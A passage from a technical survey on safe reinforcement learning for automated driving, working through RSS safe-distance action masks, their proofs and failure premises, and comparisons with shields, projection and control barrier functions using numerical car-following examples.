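| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate | 15.25 m | 31 m/s | 80.1 m | 56.3 m |
| Hold speed | 15 m | 30 m/s | 75 m | 50.9 m |
| Brake | 14.25 m | 27 m/s | 60.75 m | 35.9 m |

The gap needed is the sum of the two distances minus 39.1 metres. A comparison with the actual gap gives the mask:

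| Actual gap | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 53 m | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| 45 m | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| 30 m | not shown safe | not shown safe | not shown safe, but executed as the fallback |

The 56.3-metre limit for accelerating equals the RSS safe distance for a response time of half a second. Under RSS, a gap of 53 metres is therefore already dangerous, and the car must start to brake within the response time. The mask still lets the car hold its speed at that gap, and down to 50.9 metres, because holding speed takes less room than accelerating.

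Suppose the car holds its speed at a gap of exactly 50.9 metres just as the leading vehicle starts braking at 8 m/s². Half a second later, the leading vehicle has slowed to 21 m/s and the gap is 47.4 metres. The car now needs that whole gap to brake safely, so it has no margin left, but it can still brake in time. Every permitted action leaves the car in a state where it can brake safely, and the general guarantee for masks depends on this property.

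These figures hold only if the brakes act as soon as the program commands them. At this speed, a delay of 0.2 seconds between command and deceleration would add about 6 metres to each figure.

### When no action can be shown safe

If the car starts at a safe gap and all the assumptions hold, the mask keeps the gap above 30 metres at these speeds. The gap can still fall that low if another vehicle cuts in or the sensors detect the leading vehicle late. No action then passes the check, and the car executes the fallback action, full braking.

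A car that fails the check may still avoid a crash. If the leading vehicle continues at 25 metres per second, one step of braking slows the car to 27 metres per second and leaves a gap of 28.3 metres. Braking now needs a gap of only 21.7 metres, so it is provably safe again. After another step, the mask permits all three actions.

If the leading vehicle brakes as hard as it can, the car hits it at 8.4 m/s. If the car had held its speed for one more step before braking, the difference in speed at impact would have been 13.7 m/s. The fallback should also command the car's full braking, not just the assured 6 m/s². With 8 m/s² on a good surface, a gap of 17.2 metres would be enough, and the car would stop well short of the vehicle ahead.

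The RSS proofs do not cover a fallback that begins this late, because Hasuo's definition of a rule-abiding trajectory requires braking to begin while the safety condition still holds. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how engineers can build a braking fallback into a car with three components: a complex controller that drives, a simple controller that only executes the braking that the rules prescribe, and a switch between them. The switch activates the simple controller when the safety condition fails, and reactivates the complex one only once the condition holds robustly. In Hasuo's version, the switch acts slightly earlier, when the condition is about to fail, so the proof still applies.

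### Why simpler checks fail

To save effort, a designer might have the mask check only whether an action causes a collision within the next step. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the vehicle ahead starts to brake hard. The table shows what happens if the agent accelerates whenever this mask permits it.

| Time | Gap | Car's speed | Leading vehicle's speed | Does accelerating cause a collision in the next step? |
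| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 20 m | 30 m/s | 25 m/s | no |
| 0.5 s | 16.25 m | 31 m/s | 21 m/s | no |
| 1 s | 10 m | 32 m/s | 17 m/s | no |
| 1.5 s | 1.25 m | 33 m/s | 13 m/s | yes |

The mask first forbids accelerating at 1.5 seconds. By then braking also ends in a crash, because the gap would shrink by more than 10 metres in the next half second. The crash was already unavoidable at the start, when the car needed a gap of 35.9 metres to brake safely and had only 20. A check must therefore cover the whole time until the car has stopped, which is more than five seconds at this speed. The formula does this in a single calculation.

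Another shortcut is a fixed minimum gap. A third is a limit on the time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. It equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. The next table compares the gap the car needs to hold its speed for one step with the gap at which the time to collision is four seconds.

| Following car | Leading vehicle | Gap needed to hold speed | Gap at a time to collision of 4 s |
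| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 7.1 m | 0 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 11.8 m | 20 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 33.8 m | 0 m |
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 50.9 m | 20 m |
| 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 90 m | 120 m |

A fixed gap of 50 metres would make the car impractical in a town and would be 40 metres too short behind a stationary vehicle on a motorway. Hasuo likewise objects to using minimum distance to measure how safely a car drove, because it ignores speed.

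The time to collision takes into account only the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. When the speeds are equal it is infinite, so the car could drive one metre behind a truck at 108 km/h and pass the check. With a difference of 5 metres per second, the four-second limit requires 20 metres at any speed, which is more than the car needs in slow traffic and less than half of what it needs on a motorway. Raising the limit to just over ten seconds would make it safe for that difference at 30 metres per second, but the car would then have to keep four times the necessary distance in slow traffic, and the higher limit would still not help when the speeds are equal.

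### Wet roads and wrong assumptions

Rain lengthens both vehicles' stopping distances, which changes the mask. The table gives the gaps needed at the same speeds as before. The wet-road figures are illustrative.

| Assumed braking (following car, leading vehicle) | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry road: 6 and 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | 50.9 m | 35.9 m |
| Wet road: 4 and 6 m/s² | 83.3 m | 75.4 m | 60.4 m |
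| Wet road, leading vehicle has better tyres: 4 and 8 m/s² | 96.3 m | 88.4 m | 73.4 m |

At a gap of 60 metres, the dry-road mask permits every action, but on the wet road even braking fails the check. A car that kept using the dry-road mask in the rain would be allowed to hold its speed at a gap of 51 metres. If the leading vehicle then braked at 6 m/s², the car would hit it at 14 m/s (50 km/h). The third row shows the risk of assuming that rain weakens both vehicles' brakes equally. The formula subtracts the term for the leading vehicle's braking, so a cautious designer lowers the braking value for the following car and keeps the leading vehicle's value high.

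*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies this as a general difficulty for RSS. Operating conditions vary so much that it is hard to guarantee safety and still leave the car enough freedom to drive, especially when the car cannot reliably detect which conditions it is in. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reports that braking values that engineers fix at design time turn out either unsafe or overly cautious on a real road. It proposes adapting the safety margins to the surroundings with a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. The safety of a mask that relied on such a model would depend on how accurately the model assessed the road surface, so the model would have to be biased towards overestimating how slippery the road is.

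The choice of values matters on dry roads too. Hasuo cites an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the leading vehicle. These values raise the safe distance in the worked example from 56.3 to 87.1 metres despite the faster response, mainly because Hasuo sets the following car's braking at the hardest that is still comfortable. *ScenePilot* (2026) gives the response time and the weak braking assumed for the following car as the main reasons RSS distances are conservative. In the worked example, a car that responded at once and braked at 8 m/s² would need only 17.2 of the 56.3 metres. The weaker braking adds 18.8 metres and the response time adds the remaining 20.3.

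A value for the leading vehicle's hardest braking is more difficult to choose, because the following car cannot measure it. Suppose the leading vehicle can brake at 10 m/s². It then stops in 31.3 metres, almost 8 metres sooner than the mask allowed for, and a car that held its speed at the permitted limit hits it at 9.7 m/s. Setting the value higher makes such collisions rarer but spreads traffic out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the extreme case of infinite braking, where the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it stood still. The safe distance in the example would then be 95.3 metres, and normal traffic would be impossible. They conclude that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. That seems right for cars on public roads. In a simulator, the designer controls the other vehicles and can ensure they never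 brake harder than the mask allows for.

### When braking is itself dangerous

The mask in the example accounts only for the vehicle ahead. Suppose another vehicle follows 15 metres behind the car, also at 30 metres per second, and its driver takes one second to react. If the mask forces the car to brake at 6 m/s² and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the vehicle behind hits the car three seconds after the car starts braking, while moving 6 metres per second faster than the car. If the car braked at 3 m/s² instead, and the driver behind still braked at 6 m/s², the gap between them would never fall below 12 metres.

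The short list of actions causes part of the problem. At a gap of 45 metres, the mask forces full braking only because the agent has no milder option. Braking at 3 m/s² for one step and fully afterwards needs a gap of 43.3 metres, so it would pass the check. An agent that can see the vehicle behind could also learn to ease off earlier, at a gap of 53 metres or more, where it still has a choice. The mask does not encourage this, so the reward has to include what happens behind the car.

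Making the mask itself account for the vehicle behind would be harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule that a car must speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, but rejected it. Under their rules, each nearby vehicle sets a maximum for the car's acceleration, and the car satisfies all of them by obeying the lowest. Requiring the car to speed up would add a minimum, which could exceed the maximum set by a vehicle braking ahead. A mask's set of safe actions would then be empty. To resolve such conflicts, a program would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different kind of proof.

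In an intersection, braking can stop a car in the path of crossing traffic. Suppose a car is crossing a 20-metre-wide intersection at 10 metres per second and has covered the first 5 metres. Full braking would stop it after another 8.3 metres, while at constant speed its front would reach the far side in 1.5 seconds. RSS deals with this before the car enters. A car without right of way keeps a safe distance if it can still stop short of the other road. Once a car is stuck in the intersection, crossing drivers must brake for it if they have enough distance, even on a green light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues summarise this as "right of way is given, not taken". Neither rule helps an agent whose mask is based only on the vehicle ahead, so its designer would have to add a check that forbids entering an intersection without room to leave it.

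Steering can also be better than braking. Under RSS, a car must take evasive action if another driver breaks the rules and the manoeuvre would avoid the accident without causing a second one. Hasuo points to an extension that counts swerving as a proper response alongside braking, which shortens the distance the car has to keep. With three actions in a single lane, the agent cannot swerve.

### Who is responsible for a collision

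A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that a car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. The rules prescribe a "proper response" to every dangerous situation. For the following car, this means keeping its acceleration to at most a during the response time, then braking at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. The leading vehicle must not brake harder than b_f. A driver, human or machine, is responsible for a collision if they did not respond properly.

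In most rear-end collisions, this makes the driver behind responsible, as common sense would. If the vehicle behind hits the braking car in the example above, the driver behind is to blame for following too closely. There are exceptions, such as a vehicle that rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied these rules to simulated accidents. The researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent to cause collisions by controlling a pedestrian's movements and the noise in a car's sensors. In most of the collisions it found, the car was not at fault. In one, the car braked strongly and responded properly at every step, but the pedestrian still ran into its front corner. The researchers then changed the reward so that the search counted only collisions in which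 the car had responded improperly, such as one where sensor noise caused it not to stop for a pedestrian directly ahead. The second search is more useful to engineers looking for faults they can fix. But the first shows that a car can follow the rules throughout and still collide with someone, so designers should also count collisions where the car was not at fault when judging whether training was safe.

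In some accidents, nobody is clearly responsible. Suppose the leading vehicle swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. The following car kept a safe distance from the leading vehicle but cannot stop in time for the stationary one. RSS allowed the following car to rely on the leading vehicle keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The leading driver broke that rule but was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this gap because the alternative is to keep a full braking distance from every vehicle. At 30 metres per second, that distance is 45 metres even with braking of 10 m/s², and many drivers leave less than that on a motorway.

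### What formal verification has proved

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by hand that a car which always responds properly never hits the vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle doesn't brake harder than b_f or drive backwards. They extended the argument to several lanes, intersections and blocked views, and concluded that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules. Hand proofs can contain mistakes, and in 2022 Hasuo noted that nobody had yet put the existing proofs for RSS rules into a form a computer can check.

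Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rules prevent collisions between vehicles in the same lane, both when one car follows another and when two cars drive towards each other. The main step was to find a condition that stays true throughout the drive. For car following, the condition is that if both vehicles braked now, the following car would stop no farther along the road than the leading vehicle. The 35.9 metres for braking in the worked example expresses the same condition. The mask permits an action only if the condition will still hold afterwards.

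They also proved that the safe distance is as short as it can be, because if the vehicles start with any smaller gap, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. A designer therefore cannot shorten the distance without changing the assumptions or accepting some risk. This is a worst-case result and does not mean that a slightly smaller gap usually leads to a crash.

Even when the equations behind a mask are proven safe, the code that implements them can contain errors. Strauss and Mitsch translated their verified rules into Python, preserving the safety proof except for rounding errors, which they did not account for. They also derived a monitor that compares a running simulation with the verified model. In one test, a faulty controller let the following car accelerate for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that point, when braking would still have prevented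 the collision. The same kind of monitor could catch a faulty mask during training.

In the verified model, vehicles change their acceleration instantly. The model omits tyre friction because including it would leave the equations without an exact solution and make the proof much harder. Sideways movement remained unproved because the proofs for driving along the lane rely on a car stopping before it reverses direction, and a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents what it describes as the first formal framework for proving safety at intersections. In its experiments, the resulting safety condition prevented collisions without being overly cautious. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) instead translates the RSS rules into a logic of obligations and permissions, so that researchers can work out what the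 rules imply.

All of these proofs are conditional. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* splits the claim that RSS makes driving safe into two parts. The first is that no collision occurs if every vehicle follows the rules, which can be settled mathematically, and the second is that every vehicle follows them, which the paper acknowledges may be false.

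## What masking guarantees during exploration and what it costs

The safe-distance mask protects the car because every permitted action leaves it able to brake in time. Krasowski and colleagues state this as a guarantee for any task. Suppose the agent starts in a safe state where a safety check has verified at least one action, and every verified action leads only to safe states that also have at least one verified action. Then an agent that chooses only verified actions stays safe for the whole episode.

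### The proof by induction

Let S_safe be the set of safe states. The safety function φ(s, a) is 1 if the check has verified action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The mask permits the actions

A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}

and the check may set φ(s, a) to 1 only if every state s′ that can follow satisfies

s′ ∈ S_safe and A_φ(s′) ≠ ∅

The first state, s₀, is safe and has a permitted action. If the same is true of state s_t, the agent can pick an action from A_φ(s_t), and the condition ensures that s_{t+1} is also safe and has a permitted action. The argument repeats until the episode ends. The final state only has to be safe, since no action follows it.

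The proof does not depend on the policy, so it covers an untrained network on its first step as well as a fully trained one. It holds even if the agent always chooses the worst permitted action.

The condition looks circular because whether an action is permitted now depends on whether another will be permitted next, and so on. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to resolve this. A program can compute in advance a set of states that the agent can always stay inside, then check only whether the next state lies in that set. Or it can follow a fixed plan forward until it reaches a state where the agent can safely remain. The safe-distance mask uses the second method, with a plan to brake until the car has stopped.

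### Four premises and how they fail

The proof assumes that the agent observes the state within known error bounds, that the model covers every possible event that affects safety, that disturbances stay within limits, and that the program finishes the check in time. In the worked example, the car drives at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s and is allowed to hold its speed for one step at a gap of 50.9 metres. The table shows what happens if the leading vehicle brakes hard just as the car does this and one of the assumptions is false. The car brakes as planned from the next step on, except in the last row, where it starts one step later.

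| Premise | How it fails | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct observation | The true gap is 3 m shorter than the measured one | 6.0 m/s |
| Model covers reality | The leading vehicle hits an obstacle and stops within 5 m | 20.2 m/s |
| Bounded disturbances | An unexpected downhill slope takes 0.5 m/s² off both vehicles' braking | 6.8 m/s |
| Check completed in time | The check takes one step too long, and the car holds its speed meanwhile | 13.4 m/s |

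A mask can easily allow for an error, but only if the error has a known upper limit. If the measured gap can be up to 3 metres too long, the mask should require a measured gap of 53.9 metres. If the road can slope by as much as in the table, the mask should require 55.2 metres. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible with unbounded disturbances, such as the normally distributed noise in many statistical models.

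Correct observation is harder to ensure when the agent drives using camera images. The safety check needs a gap in metres, so another program must extract it from the image. Krasowski and colleagues point out that engineers must verify this program too. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says a major drawback of formally constrained methods is that they learn only from hand-made symbolic descriptions of the state. It proposes letting the agent use the full image to earn reward while formal constraints keep its exploration safe.

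A late check need not cause a crash. The previous check has already established that braking is safe after the current action, so the program can brake whenever the new result is not ready. But a mask that often came late would make the car brake unnecessarily. In problems larger than car following, the guarantee can require too much computation to be usable. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a precise way of computing safe sets, becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state variables.

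The remaining source of failure is the model itself. Calculations based on a model can't reveal what it omits, and this failure has the worst outcome in the table. Krasowski and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and no safeguarded agent violated a constraint. This confirms the proof without testing its premises, because they drew the disturbances from the same bounded set that the check allowed for.

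### Why a sound check forbids too much

A program usually cannot compute exactly which states may follow an action, so it computes a larger set that is certain to contain them, called an over-approximation. It permits the action only if every state in that set is safe. This check is sound, meaning that it never permits an unsafe action, but it may forbid safe ones.

Suppose a designer stores the car's mask in a table with one row for every 5 metres of gap. If the program rounds gaps down, the guarantee holds, but the mask forbids some safe actions. For example, it treats 54 metres as 50 and forbids holding speed. Rounding up breaks the guarantee, because the program then treats 55.5 metres as 60 and permits accelerating, which is safe only with a gap of at least 56.3 metres.

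Nearly all such excess comes from the assumptions in the car's formula, since Strauss and Mitsch proved that no distance shorter than the formula's is safe under them. If the leading vehicle can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the car could safely hold its speed at 37.9 metres, but a mask based on 8 m/s² requires 50.9 metres.

The agent cannot learn by driving that holding its speed in the 13 metres between the two limits is harmless, because the mask never lets it try. Training does not change the mask. An unmasked agent would learn that holding speed there is harmless, but it would also learn which other actions cause crashes by crashing. Krasowski and colleagues accept that unmasked agents may therefore sometimes learn more about their environment. They also warn that if a check is too conservative, the agent may perform only trivially safe actions, such as standing at the side of the road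 forever.

How much reward the agent loses to masking depends on the task. When both vehicles drive at 30 m/s, the mask requires a gap of at least 33.8 metres for the agent to hold its speed. A car that stays that far back instead of 20 metres arrives less than half a second later, however long the trip. If the reward is distance covered, this loss is negligible. It matters more when the goal is to stay close. In a cruise-control task in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), the agent should follow a lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. All three policies first moved closer to the lead car, and the one trained with a fixed shield, the most conservative, was the first to slow down.

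Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that safety during learning does not have to cost any final performance. They study a safety filter, a program that replaces unsafe actions after the agent has chosen them. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Their theorem says that if the agent learns a policy within ε of the best return under this filter, the policy that the agent and the filter execute together satisfies

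V(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε

in every state of that set, where V* is the return of the best policy that never fails. A mask with the same safe action set allows exactly the same behaviour, so it has the same optimum. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training and final performance that matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

The theorem applies to the end of learning and doesn't limit how long learning takes. It also compares the agent only with other policies that never fail. If the vehicle ahead could brake at 8 m/s², even once in a million steps, a perfect filter forbids every action that such braking would turn into a crash. A less cautious policy may earn more reward on average, but the mask is meant to give up that extra reward. The agent loses reward unnecessarily when the mask forbids actions that a perfect filter would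 allow, and few designers know the largest safe set exactly.

### Checking the model against observations

A program can watch for violations of the model during training. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, restrict the agent to verified actions only as long as its observations fit the verified model. They call the method justified speculative control. It uses two monitors, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X derives from the safety proof:

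- The controller monitor takes a state and an action and returns true if the action is one that the proof covers. It serves as the mask.
- The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the new state, and returns true if the model allows that transition.

Suppose the leading vehicle slows from 25 to 20 m/s in half a second. The model assumes it brakes at no more than 8 m/s², which would leave it at 21 m/s or faster, so the model monitor returns false. The algorithm then lifts the mask and lets the agent choose from all its actions, because the proof no longer shows that the verified ones are safe. This seems the wrong response for a car, because an agent without a mask might accelerate while the vehicle ahead is braking hard. Full braking isn't proven safe here either, but it is much more likely to be safe than an arbitrary action.

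Fulton and Platzer tested the method with Q-learning on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. After training, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states, excluding those where a crash was unavoidable. They counted how often the car crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the lead car, or followed steadily. In a second experiment, a random error that the model did not allow for moved the vehicles 2 units closer together in 5 per cent of steps. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

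| Condition | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Position errors, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Position errors, ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate, as the proof guarantees, and nearly all when it was slightly wrong. Fulton and Platzer's figures show that their agent fell behind more than five times as often as the ordinary Q-learning agent, although their text says it did so less often. Their agent followed steadily from fewer than 4 per cent of starting states, but that was over six times as many as for the ordinary agent. Neither agent learned to drive well, so the experiment provides little evidence about how good a policy can become under a mask.

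They also tried rewarding the agent, while the mask was lifted, for returning to states the model describes. With position errors in half of all steps, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34. At an error rate of 5 per cent it fell from 3 to 2, a difference too small to mean much.

### Starting with several models

Fulton and Platzer's later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), keeps the hard guarantee without requiring the correct model to be known in advance. The agent starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, and may take an action only if it is safe under all the remaining models. When an observation contradicts a model, the program discards that model, and the mask may then allow more actions. If one of the initial models is accurate, no observation ever contradicts it, so its constraints always apply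 and the agent stays safe.

Suppose the designer does not know whether the car can brake at 4, 5 or 6 m/s². Holding speed safely would require a gap of 88.4, 65.9 or 50.9 metres respectively, so the mask initially requires 88.4 metres. The car then brakes once on an open road and slows by 3 m/s in half a second. This rules out 4 and 5 m/s², and the required gap drops to 50.9 metres. The agent has removed needless caution without taking a risk, because braking was safe under all three models.

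One version of the algorithm prefers safe actions that help distinguish between models. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version eventually discards every wrong model, provided that in each state some safe action would show the model to be wrong. In car following, this condition fails for the most important value, the leading vehicle's maximum braking. Any number of gentle stops is consistent with a model in which that vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². The agent can learn how its own brakes perform, but it must still allow for hard braking by the vehicle ahead.

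The experiment again used cruise control. An unknown factor, redrawn for each episode, multiplied the effect of the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps each, the new method had no crashes, while justified speculative control had 204. The new method also earned substantially more reward. By design, the candidate models included one with the true factor. On a real road, a designer can't be sure that any of the models is accurate, and if none is, the guarantee fails just as it does with a single wrong model.

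### Enlarging a small safe set

Other methods start from a few states known to be safe and extend the set with experience. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) estimates how safe each state is with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every estimate a range of uncertainty. It also assumes that safety changes only gradually between similar states. A new state z counts as safe if, for some state z′ already in the set,

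l(z′) − L · d(z, z′) ≥ h

where l(z′) is the lower end of the estimated range, d is the distance between the two states, L is the fastest rate at which safety can change, and h is the required level. The agent must also be able to get back from z to the states it already trusts.

For the car, safety could be the distance left to the leading vehicle after an emergency stop. Suppose at least 2 metres must remain, and the lower estimate is 10 metres for stops that begin at a gap of 60 metres. If shortening the starting gap by one metre reduces the remaining distance by at most one metre, starting gaps down to 52 metres also count as safe. The agent can drive at those gaps, collect more data, and perhaps extend the safe set again.

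This answers the objection that a masked agent never learns which forbidden actions are harmless, but it gives up the hard guarantee. The paper proves that the set stays within the truly safe region with probability at least 1 − δ, and the proof depends on the statistical model and L being right. Oh and colleagues add that safe methods that learn a model of the system generally need a rough model and a backup controller to begin with, and that Gaussian processes do not scale well. Krasowski and colleagues nevertheless consider probabilistic methods especially suitable where nobody can put firm bounds on errors and disturbances. A hard guarantee is not available in those cases anyway.

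A designer can also accept a small risk and forbid an action only if its probability of leading to harm exceeds a threshold. Suppose the leading vehicle brakes harder than 6 m/s² in one step out of 100,000. A mask that ignores events this rare lets the car hold its speed at a gap of 37.9 metres rather than 50.9. But if the steps are independent, such braking has about a 7 per cent chance of occurring at least once in an hour of 7,200 steps, and the car may then be too close to stop.

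### Masks from short-range planning

When a full safety check takes too much computation, a program can look only a few steps ahead. *Imperative Action Masking for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Dey, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) uses Graph Plan, a classic planning algorithm, to search for a path of safe states that starts with a given action and continues for a fixed number of steps. If there is no such path, the mask forbids the action, and a person can follow the search to see why. In the game Pacman, the mask can forbid a turn into a dead end before the ghost has closed off the exit.

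Dey and colleagues trained Q-learning agents for 300 episodes on three Pacman maps and in a simulated warehouse, where a forklift has to avoid other forklifts. On the Pacman map with dead ends, the agent with their planning mask scored about +200 on average. An agent with a probabilistic shield scored about −400, no better than one without protection. In the warehouse, both methods did far better than unprotected learning, and the planning mask did slightly better than the shield with a look-ahead of four steps.

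The number of look-ahead steps was hard to choose. A very short look-ahead missed more distant dangers and a very long one blocked actions that were harmless in practice, so scores were best in between. Dey and colleagues accept that the mask misses hazards beyond the look-ahead, so the method gives no hard guarantee. At motorway speed, a four-step check would still be inadequate because, like a one-step check, it ends before the car has stopped. It would permit holding speed at any gap above 19.3 metres instead of 50.9.

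### Masks learned from violations

A mask can also be learned from data when the rules are known but the program cannot read the state directly. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku played from images of digits. The rule that no row may contain the same number twice is easy to write down, but applying it requires knowing which number each image shows. The method trains a network to translate the image into a symbolic description, then uses the rules to forbid actions. A logical circuit assigns probability zero to any description that breaks the rules, such as one with two numbers in the same cell. The network learns only from whether each move led to a violation, so nobody has to label the digits.

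Han and colleagues compared the method with six others on 16 tasks: Sudoku with numbers and with images, graph colouring, and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. With the method's learned mask, 0.1 to 6.1 per cent of training episodes had at least one violation, depending on the task. Ordinary PPO broke a rule in more than 98 per cent of episodes on 14 of the tasks, and an earlier method that learns a softer mask did so in 5.9 to 98.2 per cent. The new method also earned the highest reward, or tied for it, on every task.

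These are large improvements for puzzles, where a violation has no consequences outside the game. For a car, even the lowest rate would mean a violation in one trip out of a thousand. The rate was also highest early in training, before the network had learned to interpret the state, which is when a driving policy most needs a mask. And the network needs examples of violations to learn from, so the problem of the first crash returns unless those examples come from a simulator or, as with the Blocker, from a person's decisions to step in.

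The rules help the agent learn more from each violation. In one test, Han and colleagues trained two agents on a single forbidden move. Only that move became less likely for the agent that learned from penalties, while the agent with the learned mask also became less likely to make three related moves it had never tried.

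## Masking compared with replacing or correcting an unsafe action

In the worked example, the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, and only braking passes the safety check. The car therefore brakes whether the program masks the unsafe actions or changes an unsafe choice afterwards.

The methods differ when the car has more than one safe option. Suppose it can also brake gently, at 3 m/s², which needs a gap of 43.3 metres. The agent still prefers to accelerate. The table shows how often the car executes each action when the gap is 45 metres.

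| Method | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake gently | Brake fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement by the fallback action | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Projection to the nearest safe action | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The mask divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.2. Under the other methods, the agent still picks an unsafe action with probability 0.8, and the program replaces it with a safe one. Random replacement splits the 0.8 evenly between the two safe actions. Fallback replacement adds all of it to full braking, and projection adds all of it to gentle braking, the closest safe action to both unsafe ones.

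Only masking preserves the agent's three-to-one preference for gentle braking. Random replacement weakens this preference and, as Krasowski and colleagues note, encourages exploration at the expense of using what the agent has already learned. Fallback replacement reverses the preference. The car brakes at 5.55 m/s² on average under fallback replacement, compared with 3.15 m/s² under projection, and this difference matters to a driver close behind.

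With the same safety check, masking, replacement and correction all permit the same best policy, because an agent that proposes only safe actions never triggers an override. They differ in how easily the agent learns that policy.

### Projection and the edge of the safe set

Now suppose the car can choose any acceleration from −6 to 2 m/s². At 45 metres, accelerations from −6 to −2.3 pass the check. If the policy is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, about 95 per cent of its outputs lie above that range, and projection changes them all to −2.3. The agent gets a lot of experience of braking at −2.3 and hardly any of braking harder. Random replacement would spread the same 95 per cent evenly between −6 and −2.3. The linear rescaling that Krasowski and colleagues use as a continuous mask keeps the shape of the distribution but shrinks it to fit the safe range, so an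 output of 1 becomes −2.8.

Braking at the limit also uses up the car's margin. If the leading vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² during that half second, only full braking passes the next check. If the car had braked fully from the start, any acceleration from −6 to −1.9 m/s² would pass. Krasowski and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with a very small safe action set. They suggest projecting to a point some way inside the boundary.

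Other researchers avoid the boundary by replacing the action. Krasowski and colleagues cite Fisac and colleagues (2019), who argue that when the real world is uncertain, executing the action that leads farthest from danger works better than projection. Shao and colleagues (2021) chose a compromise in which their program samples actions close to the unsafe one, executes the nearest that passes the check, and uses a fallback if none does.

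Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. A common way to write the safety condition is a control barrier function, a number h that is zero or more as long as the system is safe. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, uses the gap minus the difference between the two stopping distances. In the worked example, h is 45 − (75 − 39.1) = 9.1 metres. The car must choose its acceleration a so that h does not fall too fast:

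dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a constant that sets how quickly the car may use up its margin, not the discount factor. In the worst case, the leading vehicle is already braking as hard as it can. Its stopping point is then fixed, and h changes only through the car's own motion, at a rate of −30 − 5a. With γ = 2, the highest value Wang's analysis allows for half-second steps, the condition gives a ≤ −2.4, close to the limit of −2.3 from the exact check. With γ = 1, it gives a ≤ −4.2, so the car brakes harder while it still has room.

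The program then looks for the control inputs closest to the agent's proposal that satisfy all such conditions. On a motorway there are several conditions, including a safe distance to the vehicle behind, and sometimes no input satisfies them all. Wang's program then drops the requirement for a safe distance behind and requires only that the two vehicles not collide. If there is still no suitable input, for instance after another driver cuts in illegally, it lets the car take longer to restore the safe distance ahead.

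### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The designer writes the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the gap is never shorter than the safe distance". A program converts the rules into an automaton, a network of states and transitions, and uses it to check which actions follow the rules. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small discrete tasks. In the car example, rounding the gap to whole metres up to 100 and both speeds to whole metres per second up to 40 would already give about 168,000 states, which the safe-distance formula does not need to list.

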